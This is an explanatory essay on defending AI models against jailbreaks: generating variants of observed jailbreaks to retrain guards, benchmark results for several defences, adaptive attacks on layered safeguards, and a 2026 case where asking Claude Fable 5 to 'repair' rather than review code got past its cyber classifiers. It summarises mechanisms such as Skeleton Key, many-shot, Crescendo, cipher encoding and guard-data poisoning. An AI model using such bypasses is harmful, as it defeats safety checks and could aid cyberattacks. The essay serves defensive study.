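Suppose the museum learns that a visitor got the treasure-hunt answer out of its chatbot with a story about an indiscreet guide. The museum wants to block similar stories too, but a classifier trained on this one example may learn little more than its wording. In jailbreak proliferation, a language model writes many prompts like the observed one, which can then be used to train or test a defence.

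In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) coined the term "rapid response" and measured how well such defences work. Much of the earlier research had sought defences that would withstand every attack, but people had publicly broken some of the strongest within hours of release. Peng and colleagues instead assumed that some new jailbreaks will always get through, and proposed that developers watch for these and block the whole group of related jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

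### How one jailbreak becomes a thousand

The generating model receives the observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. It summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak, then writes a prompt that applies this strategy to the new request. Like a root-cause description in software, the summary can be too narrow, if it mentions museum guides, or too broad, if it mentions only storytelling.

Like proliferation, automated red-teaming uses a language model to write attacks, but it looks for new and varied ones and doesn't need a known jailbreak to start from. It is closer to fuzzing, while proliferation is closer to variant analysis. A developer who has just discovered a jailbreak in real use probably needs proliferation first, because attackers already have that jailbreak and can adapt it. Red-teaming is more likely to find weaknesses that nobody has used yet.

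The generating model doesn't always stay close to the seed. In one case, Peng and colleagues wanted a prompt asking how to build a weapon, but the model wrote one asking how to build an emergency warning signal. They seem to have kept such failures, since the size of their training sets matches the full number of prompts they generated. They didn't report how many of the generated prompts worked as attacks, so the experiment's variant yield is unknown. A defence can still learn from a prompt that resembles an attack but fails, much as an engineer can learn from harmless code that almost matches a query.

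### The Rapid Response experiment

Peng and colleagues chose six known attack strategies. They also prepared a modified version of each, which the defences were not given in advance, to imitate an attacker who adjusts a jailbreak after a developer blocks it.

| Strategy | General mechanism | Change in the unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacking model repeatedly revises the prompt | Alters some of the words |
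| ReNeLLM | Places the request inside another task | Uses a different kind of task |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Adds more pressure to comply |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Shows the model many examples of compliance | Shows more examples |
| Crescendo | Approaches the subject gradually over several messages | Disguises the text of the messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different encoding |

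The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier made by Meta, checked each user prompt before it reached the model. The researchers used separate sets of 100 harmful requests for the observed examples, the tests on the same strategies, and the tests on unseen variants, so a defence couldn't succeed just by memorising requests.

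For each strategy, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 1,000 prompts based on the observed examples. Peng and colleagues then compared five defences that used them:

- Regular expressions, which are patterns of characters, block any prompt that matches one of them.
- Guard fine-tuning gives Llama Guard further training on the jailbreaks and on harmless prompts.
- The embedding method turns each prompt into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and trains a simple classifier on those numbers.
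- The few-shot method shows Llama Guard the five known jailbreaks most similar to the prompt it is judging.
- The defence prompt adds text to the user's message that reminds the target model of its principles.

Peng and colleagues found that guard fine-tuning worked best. After one observed example of each strategy, it reduced the average attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on unseen variants. If half of all attacks had worked beforehand, about 0.2% of those using the same strategies would still work, compared with 3.2% of the variants. The variants would then succeed about 16 times as often, although the defence would still stop most of those that had worked before.

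The multiple of 240 is imprecise. Many-shot jailbreaking never worked on GPT-4o, which left 17 combinations of strategy and model and about 1,700 test attacks. Even if every attack had worked at first, a 99.6% reduction would leave only about seven successes, and a few more or fewer would change the multiple considerably. The difference between the two kinds of test is still probably too large to depend on a few cases.

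The researchers also measured refusals of harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All five methods raised the refusal rate by an amount Peng and colleagues considered acceptable, and guard fine-tuning raised it very little. But the harmless prompts in the guard's training also came from WildChat, so, as the researchers acknowledged, the guard may have partly learned what WildChat queries look like. Results on ordinary queries also don't show whether the guard would block a novelist's request for help with a story about an indiscreet guide.

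### Why patterns of characters lost more on unseen variants

Regular expressions cut the success of the same strategies more than 15-fold after one example of each, but their performance fell much further than the fine-tuned guard's on unseen variants. Peng and colleagues did not explain this gap, but the way they made the patterns suggests a likely cause.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to write a pattern for every observed or generated jailbreak, with up to five attempts at each. A pattern had to match the jailbreak it was based on and none of a set of known harmless prompts. The check on harmless prompts is necessary, but it favours narrow patterns. A pattern that covers the words "guide" and "no secrets" in the museum attack is unlikely to block harmless prompts, but it will miss a variant about a librarian who can't keep quiet.

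Several of the unseen variants misspell, translate or encode the request, which replaces many of the characters such patterns match but keeps the meaning. Simple code signatures can miss a copied function for the same reason after a programmer rewrites it. The fine-tuned guard can use other features of a prompt, including what the user is asking for.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the embedding method also did much worse on unseen variants, even though it is supposed to represent meaning. It combined a small general-purpose embedding model with a very simple classifier, and may have been poor at reading disguised text. Llama Guard is a much larger model that could already recognise many harmful requests. The defence prompt, which relies on the target model's own judgement instead of detecting attacks, sometimes did better on the unseen variants than on the original strategies.

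### What the generated examples added

To test whether proliferation itself caused the improvement, Peng and colleagues varied the number of generated prompts while keeping one observed example per strategy. When they used no generated prompts, they repeated the observed jailbreak to keep the training set the same size. With only these repeats, the fine-tuned guard let through 12% of attacks, averaged over the same strategies and the unseen variants. With 1,000 generated prompts per strategy, it let through about 1.3%. Since the amount of training data was the same, the variety of the examples must have made the difference.

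Other defences gained less. Attack success rates against regular expressions and embeddings roughly halved. The defence prompt worked better than the fine-tuned guard without generated prompts, but it hardly improved as the researchers added them. The choice of defence might therefore depend on how many variants a developer can generate.

Peng and colleagues found that replacing the weakest generating model with the strongest lowered the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, although some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. They describe this gain as modest in their introduction and substantial in the caption to their graph. It is large in itself but much smaller than the reduction of nearly 90% from generating more prompts. The other four defences gained little from a stronger model. On these results, a developer with a limited budget should generate more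 prompts before paying for a better model to write them.

### How new the unseen variants were

The 15-fold figure is the most relevant to variant analysis, but the unseen variants were not completely new to the guard. Peng and colleagues trained each guard on all six strategies together. The unseen version of PAIR misspells and translates words, and the version of ReNeLLM used in training could already do both. The unseen version of Crescendo encodes its messages, and the training data already included encoded requests from Cipher. Some of the tests may therefore show that the guard can recognise a new combination of two familiar tricks.

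This matters less to a developer who faces many attacks at once, since a real guard would also learn from all of them. It matters more for deciding whether two jailbreaks have a common cause. The headline results can't settle that, because the guard had learned from every strategy, leaving no unseen ones for comparison.

Other researchers use "unseen" for a harder test. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) divides seven attacks into three that its defence should largely cover and four that it treats as unseen, and the unseen ones are separate attacks. The same word can describe a new encoding in one paper and a different strategy in another. A success rate against unseen attacks is hard to interpret unless the researchers describe how those attacks differ from the ones in training.

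*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) shows how a guard can fail against new strategies when nobody updates it. It tested a version of Llama Guard on 100 harmful requests, first in plain language and then in three disguises that the guard had not met in training. The guard blocked 72% of the plain requests, 50% when a set of instructions surrounded the request, 20% when the attack used program code, and 12% when it encoded the text. Because the requests were the same each time, the disguises caused the drop. The guard also missed 28% of the plain requests, a problem that work on variants would not solve.

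### Noticing the jailbreak in the first place

A developer can't generate variants of a jailbreak that nobody has noticed. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could detect harmful replies after sending them, but not while the model was writing them. This is plausible if a thorough check is too slow or expensive to run on every reply before the user sees it. In the experiment, the researchers used an automated judge to identify successful attacks and treated its labels as correct. A real developer will miss some successful jailbreaks and discover others late.

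The harm from that delay depends on what the first successful attacker can do. If a jailbreak makes a chatbot repeat a rude word, the developer can block it the next day with little harm done, but that is too late if one reply could give someone decisive help with a weapon. Peng and colleagues thought rapid response suited misuse that requires many exchanges, and might be inadequate where a single reply can cause substantial harm. They suggested paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, which helps most if honest users find the same strategies as malicious ones.

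*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of changes in jailbreaks over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained a detector every week on new prompts, using its own classifications as the labels. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand harmless queries, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with no human labelling after the first month. Unlike proliferation, which uses generated prompts, this method uses real ones. It works when each new jailbreak resembles earlier ones closely enough for the detector to recognise it, so it can follow a gradual change but will miss a sudden one.

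The data may make jailbreaks seem to change more gradually than they do. Many came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and Piet and colleagues sampled them each day in proportion to their votes, so a popular jailbreak could reappear for months. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to get around it. Developers today would be unwise to expect the same 0.3%.

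Piet and colleagues tested a second method for jailbreaks that the detector doesn't recognise. It separates the reusable part of a suspicious prompt from the harmful request, attaches that part to several other harmful requests, and checks whether a model answers them. With a false-alarm rate of 1% on harmless queries, this method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it found some new kinds of attack that the detector missed. It could supply the seeds that rapid response needs, at least for jailbreaks that work on many requests. It might miss a narrow jailbreak that stops working when the request changes.

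### Rapid response on newer models

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the approach in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards and that OpenAI has proposed similar methods that use AI agents. Results from these developers would be more useful than those from outside researchers, because the developers can see real attacks on their current models.

Huang and colleagues also rebuilt the method with newer models. They used Llama Guard 4, which is 50% larger than the guard in the original experiment, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models write the variants. GPT and Claude models refused to write them, which is an obstacle for outside researchers who want to use those models for defence. The team trained the guard until it correctly classified at least 90% of held-out examples for each of three strategies. This suggests that newer models can still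 learn from generated variants. However, the team chose 90% as a training target, and the held-out examples came from the same strategies, so the figure doesn't show how well the guard would stop a modified attack.

The paper's main result is that an attacker who can get tampered examples into the retraining process can make the updated classifier block harmless requests or miss jailbreaks it would otherwise catch.

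The original figures also may not hold for today's models, since Maple and colleagues couldn't always reproduce published success rates. The next version of their benchmark will exclude any model that helped generate the attacks or judge the replies, because including it could distort the comparison.

Newer models' better resistance doesn't seem to come only from training on known examples. As part of tests involving more than 48,000 attacks, Xu and colleagues trained older models further on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests used to test models. Newer models still generally had lower average attack success rates. If they had merely memorised the benchmark, the extra training should have let the older models catch up. This comparison concerns the main models, but it suggests that a developer can't make an old system as robust as a new one just by adding the latest known attacks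 to its training.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

Most of these tests use attacks that someone prepared without knowing about the defence. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) separates attackers who don't know about the defence from those who know that some defence is present and those who know exactly how it works and can search for a way around it. The paper's defence inserts punctuation into each prompt at positions chosen by an automated search. It doesn't have to recognise the attack, because many jailbreaks stop working after small changes to their text.

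Reš and colleagues tested the defence against 22 types of attack on 33 open models, and a judge scored each reply from 0 for no help to 10 for complete compliance. The most common score fell from 10 to 2, while the average score for answers to harmless questions fell slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35. Some attacks still obtained fully harmful replies, and Reš and colleagues don't claim that the defence would withstand someone who knew its rule. A single rule that works on so many attacks is encouraging for developers worried about variants, but attackers can study a fixed rule and write a variant that avoids it.

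In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) gave attackers that knowledge. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, and ran attacks that searched for a way past each one. Every attack used the same 100 harmful requests, and they ran each search three times.

A safeguard that blocked prompts containing improbable text stopped every prompt that ended in apparent gibberish, but none of the 100 fluent prompts written by an automated search. Another safeguard, which read the model's internal activity, blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in plain form, but none of the 300 attacks designed to avoid it. Testing the first only on gibberish prompts, or the second only on plain requests, would have made it seem far more effective than it was.

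### One guard against two kinds of attack

The most striking reversal involved the guard model, an existing safety classifier that checked both prompts and replies. In the first family of attacks, a genetic search recombined stock sentences to frame the harmful request, building new candidates from the best earlier ones. It succeeded in 74% of attempts on the undefended model and 3% through the guard. None of the other six safeguards brought the rate below 65%.

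In the second family, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompt. This attack was weaker against the undefended model but got through the guard far more often.

| Safeguard | Success of the genetic search | Success of the rewriting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| System prompt encouraging refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Voting over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
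| *Median candidates tried per request* | *720* | *24* |

The genetic search tried 30 times as many candidates as the rewriting model, which could explain why it did so much better on the undefended model. That difference can't explain why the rewriting model got through the guard more than six times as often as the genetic search. Of the 64 attempts that got through the guard in either family, 55 succeeded only for the rewriting model and six only for the genetic search.

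Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to the guard recognising the stock framing sentences as signs of a jailbreak, whereas the rewriting model changed the request itself into something that looked harmless. About 81% of the second family's attempts failed against the guard, but most of those would have failed anyway, since 78% failed with no safeguard. The researchers ran a separate search against each safeguard, so the fall in the success rate from 22% to 19% doesn't exactly measure what the guard would block on a fixed set of prompts.

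The results for the system prompt were almost the opposite. It made no difference to the genetic search but cut the rewriting model's success by about two-thirds. A developer who tested only against the genetic search would keep the guard and discard the system prompt, while one who tested only against the rewriting model would probably do the reverse.

These results come from an old, easily jailbroken model and a guard that nobody had retrained on either family. Rapid response might well have closed the gap by adding the rewritten prompts to the guard's training data. The developer would then need to test the guard on a third family to see whether it had improved in general or only against the second.

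Requests that look natural are a particular problem for this kind of training because they may have no recognisable strategy to learn. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, found that GPT-4o refused all 100 original harmful requests but complied with at least one of about 1,000 natural rewordings for 89 of them. On average, about 36 of the 1,000 rewordings worked (3.6%). In *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, a talk about this work, Addepalli (2025) put the share of requests with at least one successful rewording at more than 90%, but the talk's published summary wrongly describes this as the share of rewordings that worked.

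### Adding more safeguards

Several safeguards together may stop variants that any one of them misses, and this works best when they fail on different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't show that the safeguards they tested did. The same harmful requests tended to get past different safeguards, but two runs of the same attack on the undefended model agreed about as much on which requests succeeded. Much of the overlap seems to have arisen because some requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard was in place.

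Testing the safeguards separately also made the combination look stronger than it was. With the guard removed, 47% of requests got past all six remaining safeguards when the researchers attacked each one on its own, but 57% did when they attacked the six together. The strongest of the six alone let 65% through, so combining them still helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested.

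All seven safeguards together, including the guard, let through about 2% of attacks from the genetic search, little better than the 3% for the guard alone. But they also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused, while the undefended model refused eight. On a second collection of 400 harmless requests, the full set refused 398.

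## The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 and its repair

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic had to choose between missing attacks and refusing harmless requests. The two models are the same underlying system, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and had safety classifiers meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks.

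### From release to restored access

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

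The formal order, an export control, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night. Two weeks later the government let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

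### What the Amazon researchers found

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed first-hand account of Amazon's paper. Katie Moussouris, the firm's chief executive, wrote it after Anthropic privately showed her the paper. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

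Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. She said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to a report in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, although Moussouris acknowledged that colleagues who signed early hadn't read the paper. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, also explains the concern that an attacker could use the same kind of request to look for flaws, since a model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it. The test scripts could help an attacker too, because a test that confirms a repair usually has to trigger the flaw in the unrepaired program, which is often the first step towards an exploit.

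Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, said the company had seen the technique used to identify a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added on 30 June that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models, and it reported that several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reportedly write the same exploit code.

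The government published much less about what it thought the jailbreak could do. Its letter contained no details, according to Anthropic. The fullest public account came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who wrote on X that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly", Tom's Hardware reported. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated. Anthropic argued that other models could do the same, but officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026).

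Anthropic seems to have judged the technique by what it had produced, while Sacks's account suggests that officials were more worried about the safeguards on Mythos, because a gap that exposed simple flaws in one test might expose serious ones in harder code. The Amazon tests, as Moussouris and Anthropic describe them, can't show whether it would. They used known or planted vulnerabilities, and those Anthropic reviewed appeared relatively simple, so even an unrestricted Mythos could not have shown what it does better than other models. Answering the question would require trying the technique on flaws that only a model of that level can find, and neither side has published such a test.

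The order is a poor measure of how serious the jailbreak was, because officials may have had other reasons for it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a separate worry that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of "diversion risks" when he announced the end of the controls. In export control, diversion means that a technology reaches people who were not supposed to have it.

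### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful, many that are ambiguous, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose the museum tells its chatbot to refuse every question about the treasure hunt, even about when it starts. A visitor who tricks the chatbot into giving the start time has got past a safeguard without learning a secret.

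Anthropic would call that a minor jailbreak, since it reaches little beyond the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a range of them. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor, including Amazon's, and said nobody had found a universal one.

The exploit code makes Amazon's finding harder to classify. In a follow-up post after the relaunch, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity tasks into four groups. It lists repairing known vulnerabilities as benign and finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk, but it lists exploit development as high-risk and intends Fable 5 to block it. By task type alone, the classifiers let through something they were meant to stop. The jailbreak is minor only if one also considers how little the code added to what weaker models could write.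 That is a reasonable way to judge harm, but an outsider can't apply it without testing those models.

### What the 99% figure covers

Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks "the specific technique" in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it said, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It did not publish how many attempts it made, how much they differed, or how often variants of the technique succeed. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, tried the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but it gives no CAISI figures.

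How much the repair achieved depends on what the new classifier learned to block. The narrowest description of the old classifier's failure is that it missed a particular wording. If the new classifier recognises only that wording, the fix is incomplete and a paraphrase may get past it. A broader description is that the old classifier allowed a request to repair code even though the answer would reveal the same flaws as a security review. The broadest is that it allowed programming tasks whose results reveal a vulnerability. Blocking all such tasks would interfere with a great deal of ordinary debugging.

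Anthropic says the classifier targets the behaviour in the report, which suggests it covers more than the wording. It also says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. These false alarms don't show how broad the repair is, because programmers ask for code fixes in the same ordinary words every day, and even a classifier that had learned only the wording would flag many of those requests.

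Before the repair, Moussouris argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. The extra false alarms support the second claim. The 99% figure would be evidence against the first claim only if it also held for variants of the jailbreak.

The repair may also make little practical difference for flaws as simple as those in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. The classifier matters much more for flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, so a high blocking rate on those would be better evidence that the repair had worked.

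Anthropic has since put more weight on who is asking. In October 2026 it expanded a programme that gives verified security professionals access with fewer blocks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Verifying users avoids having to infer their intentions from a request that an attacker and a defender might word identically. Anthropic tested its newer model Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. The safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt without special access, but none with the settings for approved teams that test systems by attacking them, and the model completed 34 of those. The public can still ask Anthropic's generally available models to patch known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in code they own.

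### How a test of variants might work

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended a standing government process that would reproduce a reported attack "and its variants" and try them on other developers' models. For the Fable 5 technique, testers could first write down what they think the old classifier missed. They would then prepare one set of requests that applies the original technique to new code, another that rewords it, and a third that uses different tasks with the same suspected cause. They would also need harmless requests from ordinary programmers to measure false alarms.

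The testers would withhold most of these requests from the people training the classifier, then run each one several times against the old and new versions. If the new classifier blocked the original technique but missed the reworded requests, it would have learned little more than the wording. If it also blocked the different tasks and still allowed ordinary programming, the description of the cause would probably be correct. The code should include some flaws that weaker models can find and some that they can't, so that the testers can also see what an attacker would gain.

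A claim that the repair blocks 99% of variants would need a fairly large test. The testers would have to try nearly 400 separate variants without one success before the upper end of the 95% interval for the success rate (calculated with Wilson's formula, as for Google's counts of zero-days) fell below 1%.

The nearest published test is in *AI Security Leaderboard* by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who ran it for the non-profit FAR.AI in the week of 13 July, after the repair. They expected developers to have blocked well-known prompts, so they took the mechanisms from public jailbreaks and wrote new versions. The resulting 67 building blocks can be combined into more than 100 million variants. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas.

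*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The same method found 63 universal jailbreaks of xAI's Grok 4.5 among random combinations and 385 among expert-chosen ones, so it can find them. But with no successes in 1,000 random combinations, up to about 0.4% of such combinations could still be universal jailbreaks of Fable 5. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its tools would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5.

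These results are good evidence that Fable 5 resists common techniques, but weak evidence about the repair. Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, and a variant of Amazon's technique could work on some code and still fall well short of 75%. They also found no universal jailbreak of Opus 4.8, an older model, so Fable 5 might have done equally well before the new classifier.

They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which can be much stronger. CNAS, citing the document Anthropic published with Fable 5, says the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

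### How severity scores treat breadth

During the dispute, developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published it in its follow-up post. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

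An assessor adds up four scores. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. Ease of weaponisation reflects how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability reflects how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total sets a minimum level, which the assessor may raise but not lower.

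If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other three criteria. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have scored highly. Today the same output would provide no capability gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

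Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would probably also be rated CJS-0, even though it worked on several vulnerabilities and the press had published its wording. The scale therefore gives decisive weight to the argument Anthropic had made against the government. That doesn't make the criterion wrong, since CNAS independently proposed considering whether a jailbreak unlocks anything new. But an assessor who tests a technique only on easy flaws could rate it CJS-0 too early.

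This scale measures breadth across behaviours, so a technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0 for breadth even if an attacker can phrase it in 50 ways. This is sensible for measuring harm, but the score doesn't reflect how hard the jailbreak is to repair. Anthropic accounts for that separately by letting an assessor raise the level of a jailbreak that has no near-term fix.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, released a similar scheme in late 2026. It scores jailbreaks from zero to three on each of four measures, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A jailbreak scores zero on capability scope, the scheme's version of breadth, only if it works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it to others. An assessor would therefore have to try some variants before awarding a zero. A jailbreak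 scores three if it works, without specific redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scheme before then.

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports it received or whether any described a variant of Amazon's technique.

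### 0DIN's catalogue of known jailbreaks

0DIN pays researchers for reports of jailbreaks, keeps a catalogue of those that have worked, and tests each new model against it. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 130 of the jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before the test was finished, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum.

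This is a regression test in the engineering sense, which runs old test cases on a new version to see which ones fail. It tries many seeds unchanged and generates no new attacks from them, so the 11 successes are not a variant yield. They could all exploit one weakness in Fable 5 or 11 different ones, and nobody can tell which from the total.

The fall from 91 to 11 is also hard to interpret. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say how much of it 0DIN had run on Fable 5 when the test ended. If 0DIN had run only a tenth of it, 11 successes would suggest that Fable 5 was about as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. The fall from 130 to 91 doesn't have this problem, as long as the catalogue stayed the same between the two tests.

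0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of testing, and Hall's article advertises it, so the company benefits if readers conclude that every new model needs checking against a catalogue. Hall also says Fable 5 went offline because of a jailbreak that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published days earlier, whereas Anthropic, Sacks and Moussouris all point to a report from researchers. Their version is more convincing because all three had direct knowledge of the dispute, and Sacks disagreed with the other two about almost everything else that mattered in it.

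Even a complete run would not show why the old jailbreaks had stopped working. Developers may have trained the model to resist the underlying mechanisms, or only blocked prompts already in circulation, as Timm and colleagues expected. 0DIN could investigate by writing new attacks that use the same mechanisms as jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 but failed on Fable 5. If many of the new attacks worked on Fable 5, the drop in the count would mostly reflect blocked prompts.

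## What a high variant yield reveals about the defences

Suppose a tester spends an afternoon on the museum's chatbot and turns one jailbreak into 40 that work. Many people would conclude that the museum had built its safeguards badly. They may be right, but the conclusion depends on several steps:

1. The 40 jailbreaks share a cause that the safeguards should have covered.
2. The tester found them cheaply.
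3. Safeguards aimed at that cause would have left few jailbreaks to find, so the museum's safeguards covered only particular instances.
4. The process that produced such safeguards has probably left other failures.

The same reasoning applies to a software vendor whose patch leaves variants behind. The first three steps concern a single defence, but the last concerns the organisation that built it, and a vendor with a sound process can still release a poor patch.

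### Whether the variants have a common cause

Grouping variants too loosely can make a defence look much worse than it is. Horn's five extra Mali bugs, for example, would count against Arm's repair of the write flags, though no repair of those flags could have removed them. The tester should write down the suspected cause before counting, then count only the variants that a repair of that cause would stop. At the museum, 35 of the 40 jailbreaks might be rewordings of the story about the indiscreet guide, and the other five might use encodings. The tester would then have found two weaknesses, one of them 35 times.

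Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, counted flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long given priority to security. People often reported several related flaws at once, after discovering a new type of flaw, a new way of searching, or a badly written piece of code. The researchers counted closely related flaws as one if people had identified them within a few days of each other, because their statistics required independent events. Someone assessing a single patch would want to list those flaws separately, since the patch should have covered each one.

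The defender must also have had a fair chance of knowing about the cause. By Stone's account, Apple was unlikely to learn of its font flaw from Microsoft's fix. The Pixel flaw is stronger evidence against Arm than the font flaw is against Apple, because Arm had already fixed the same mistake in its own driver.

### What the search cost

A large enough search can find many flaws in software that is improving. OpenSSL is a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. The project received much more attention after Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read a server's memory, was discovered in 2014. By the end of 2016, its developers were making three times as many code changes a month and had made the code much less complex, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). People had also found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, so anyone who judged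 OpenSSL by the number of known flaws would have thought it was getting worse. Not all of these were variants of Heartbleed, but variant counts can mislead in the same way.

Better methods have the same effect as more effort. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, notes that a sudden rise in discoveries may mean someone has invented a new way to search. An AI agent might now find in an hour a variant that would have taken an engineer a month in 2020. A customer deciding whether to install the software today should care about how quickly an agent can find variants, because attackers can use similar agents. But the time an engineer would have needed in 2020 is a fairer measure of whether the developers were careless then.

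The most useful comparison applies the same search, with the same budget, to several products or versions. FAR.AI did this when it estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 and of Fable 5. Terra Security's count of broken fixes can't support such a comparison, because nobody recorded how hard people searched.

### Whether a better defence would have left fewer

One correct repair removed every variant of a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler passes up to 14 arguments to a function separately, and packs 15 or more into an array. When there are 15 arguments, the compiled program reads them from an array. But for one kind of assignment, the compiler checked the number of arguments against the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked. The program then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it shouldn't have.

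*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two repairs of this flaw. The mruby developers fixed the cause by correcting the limit in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check near where the program had crashed. This stopped the reported crash, which came from assigning to part of a string, but a similar assignment to part of an array still read the wrong memory.

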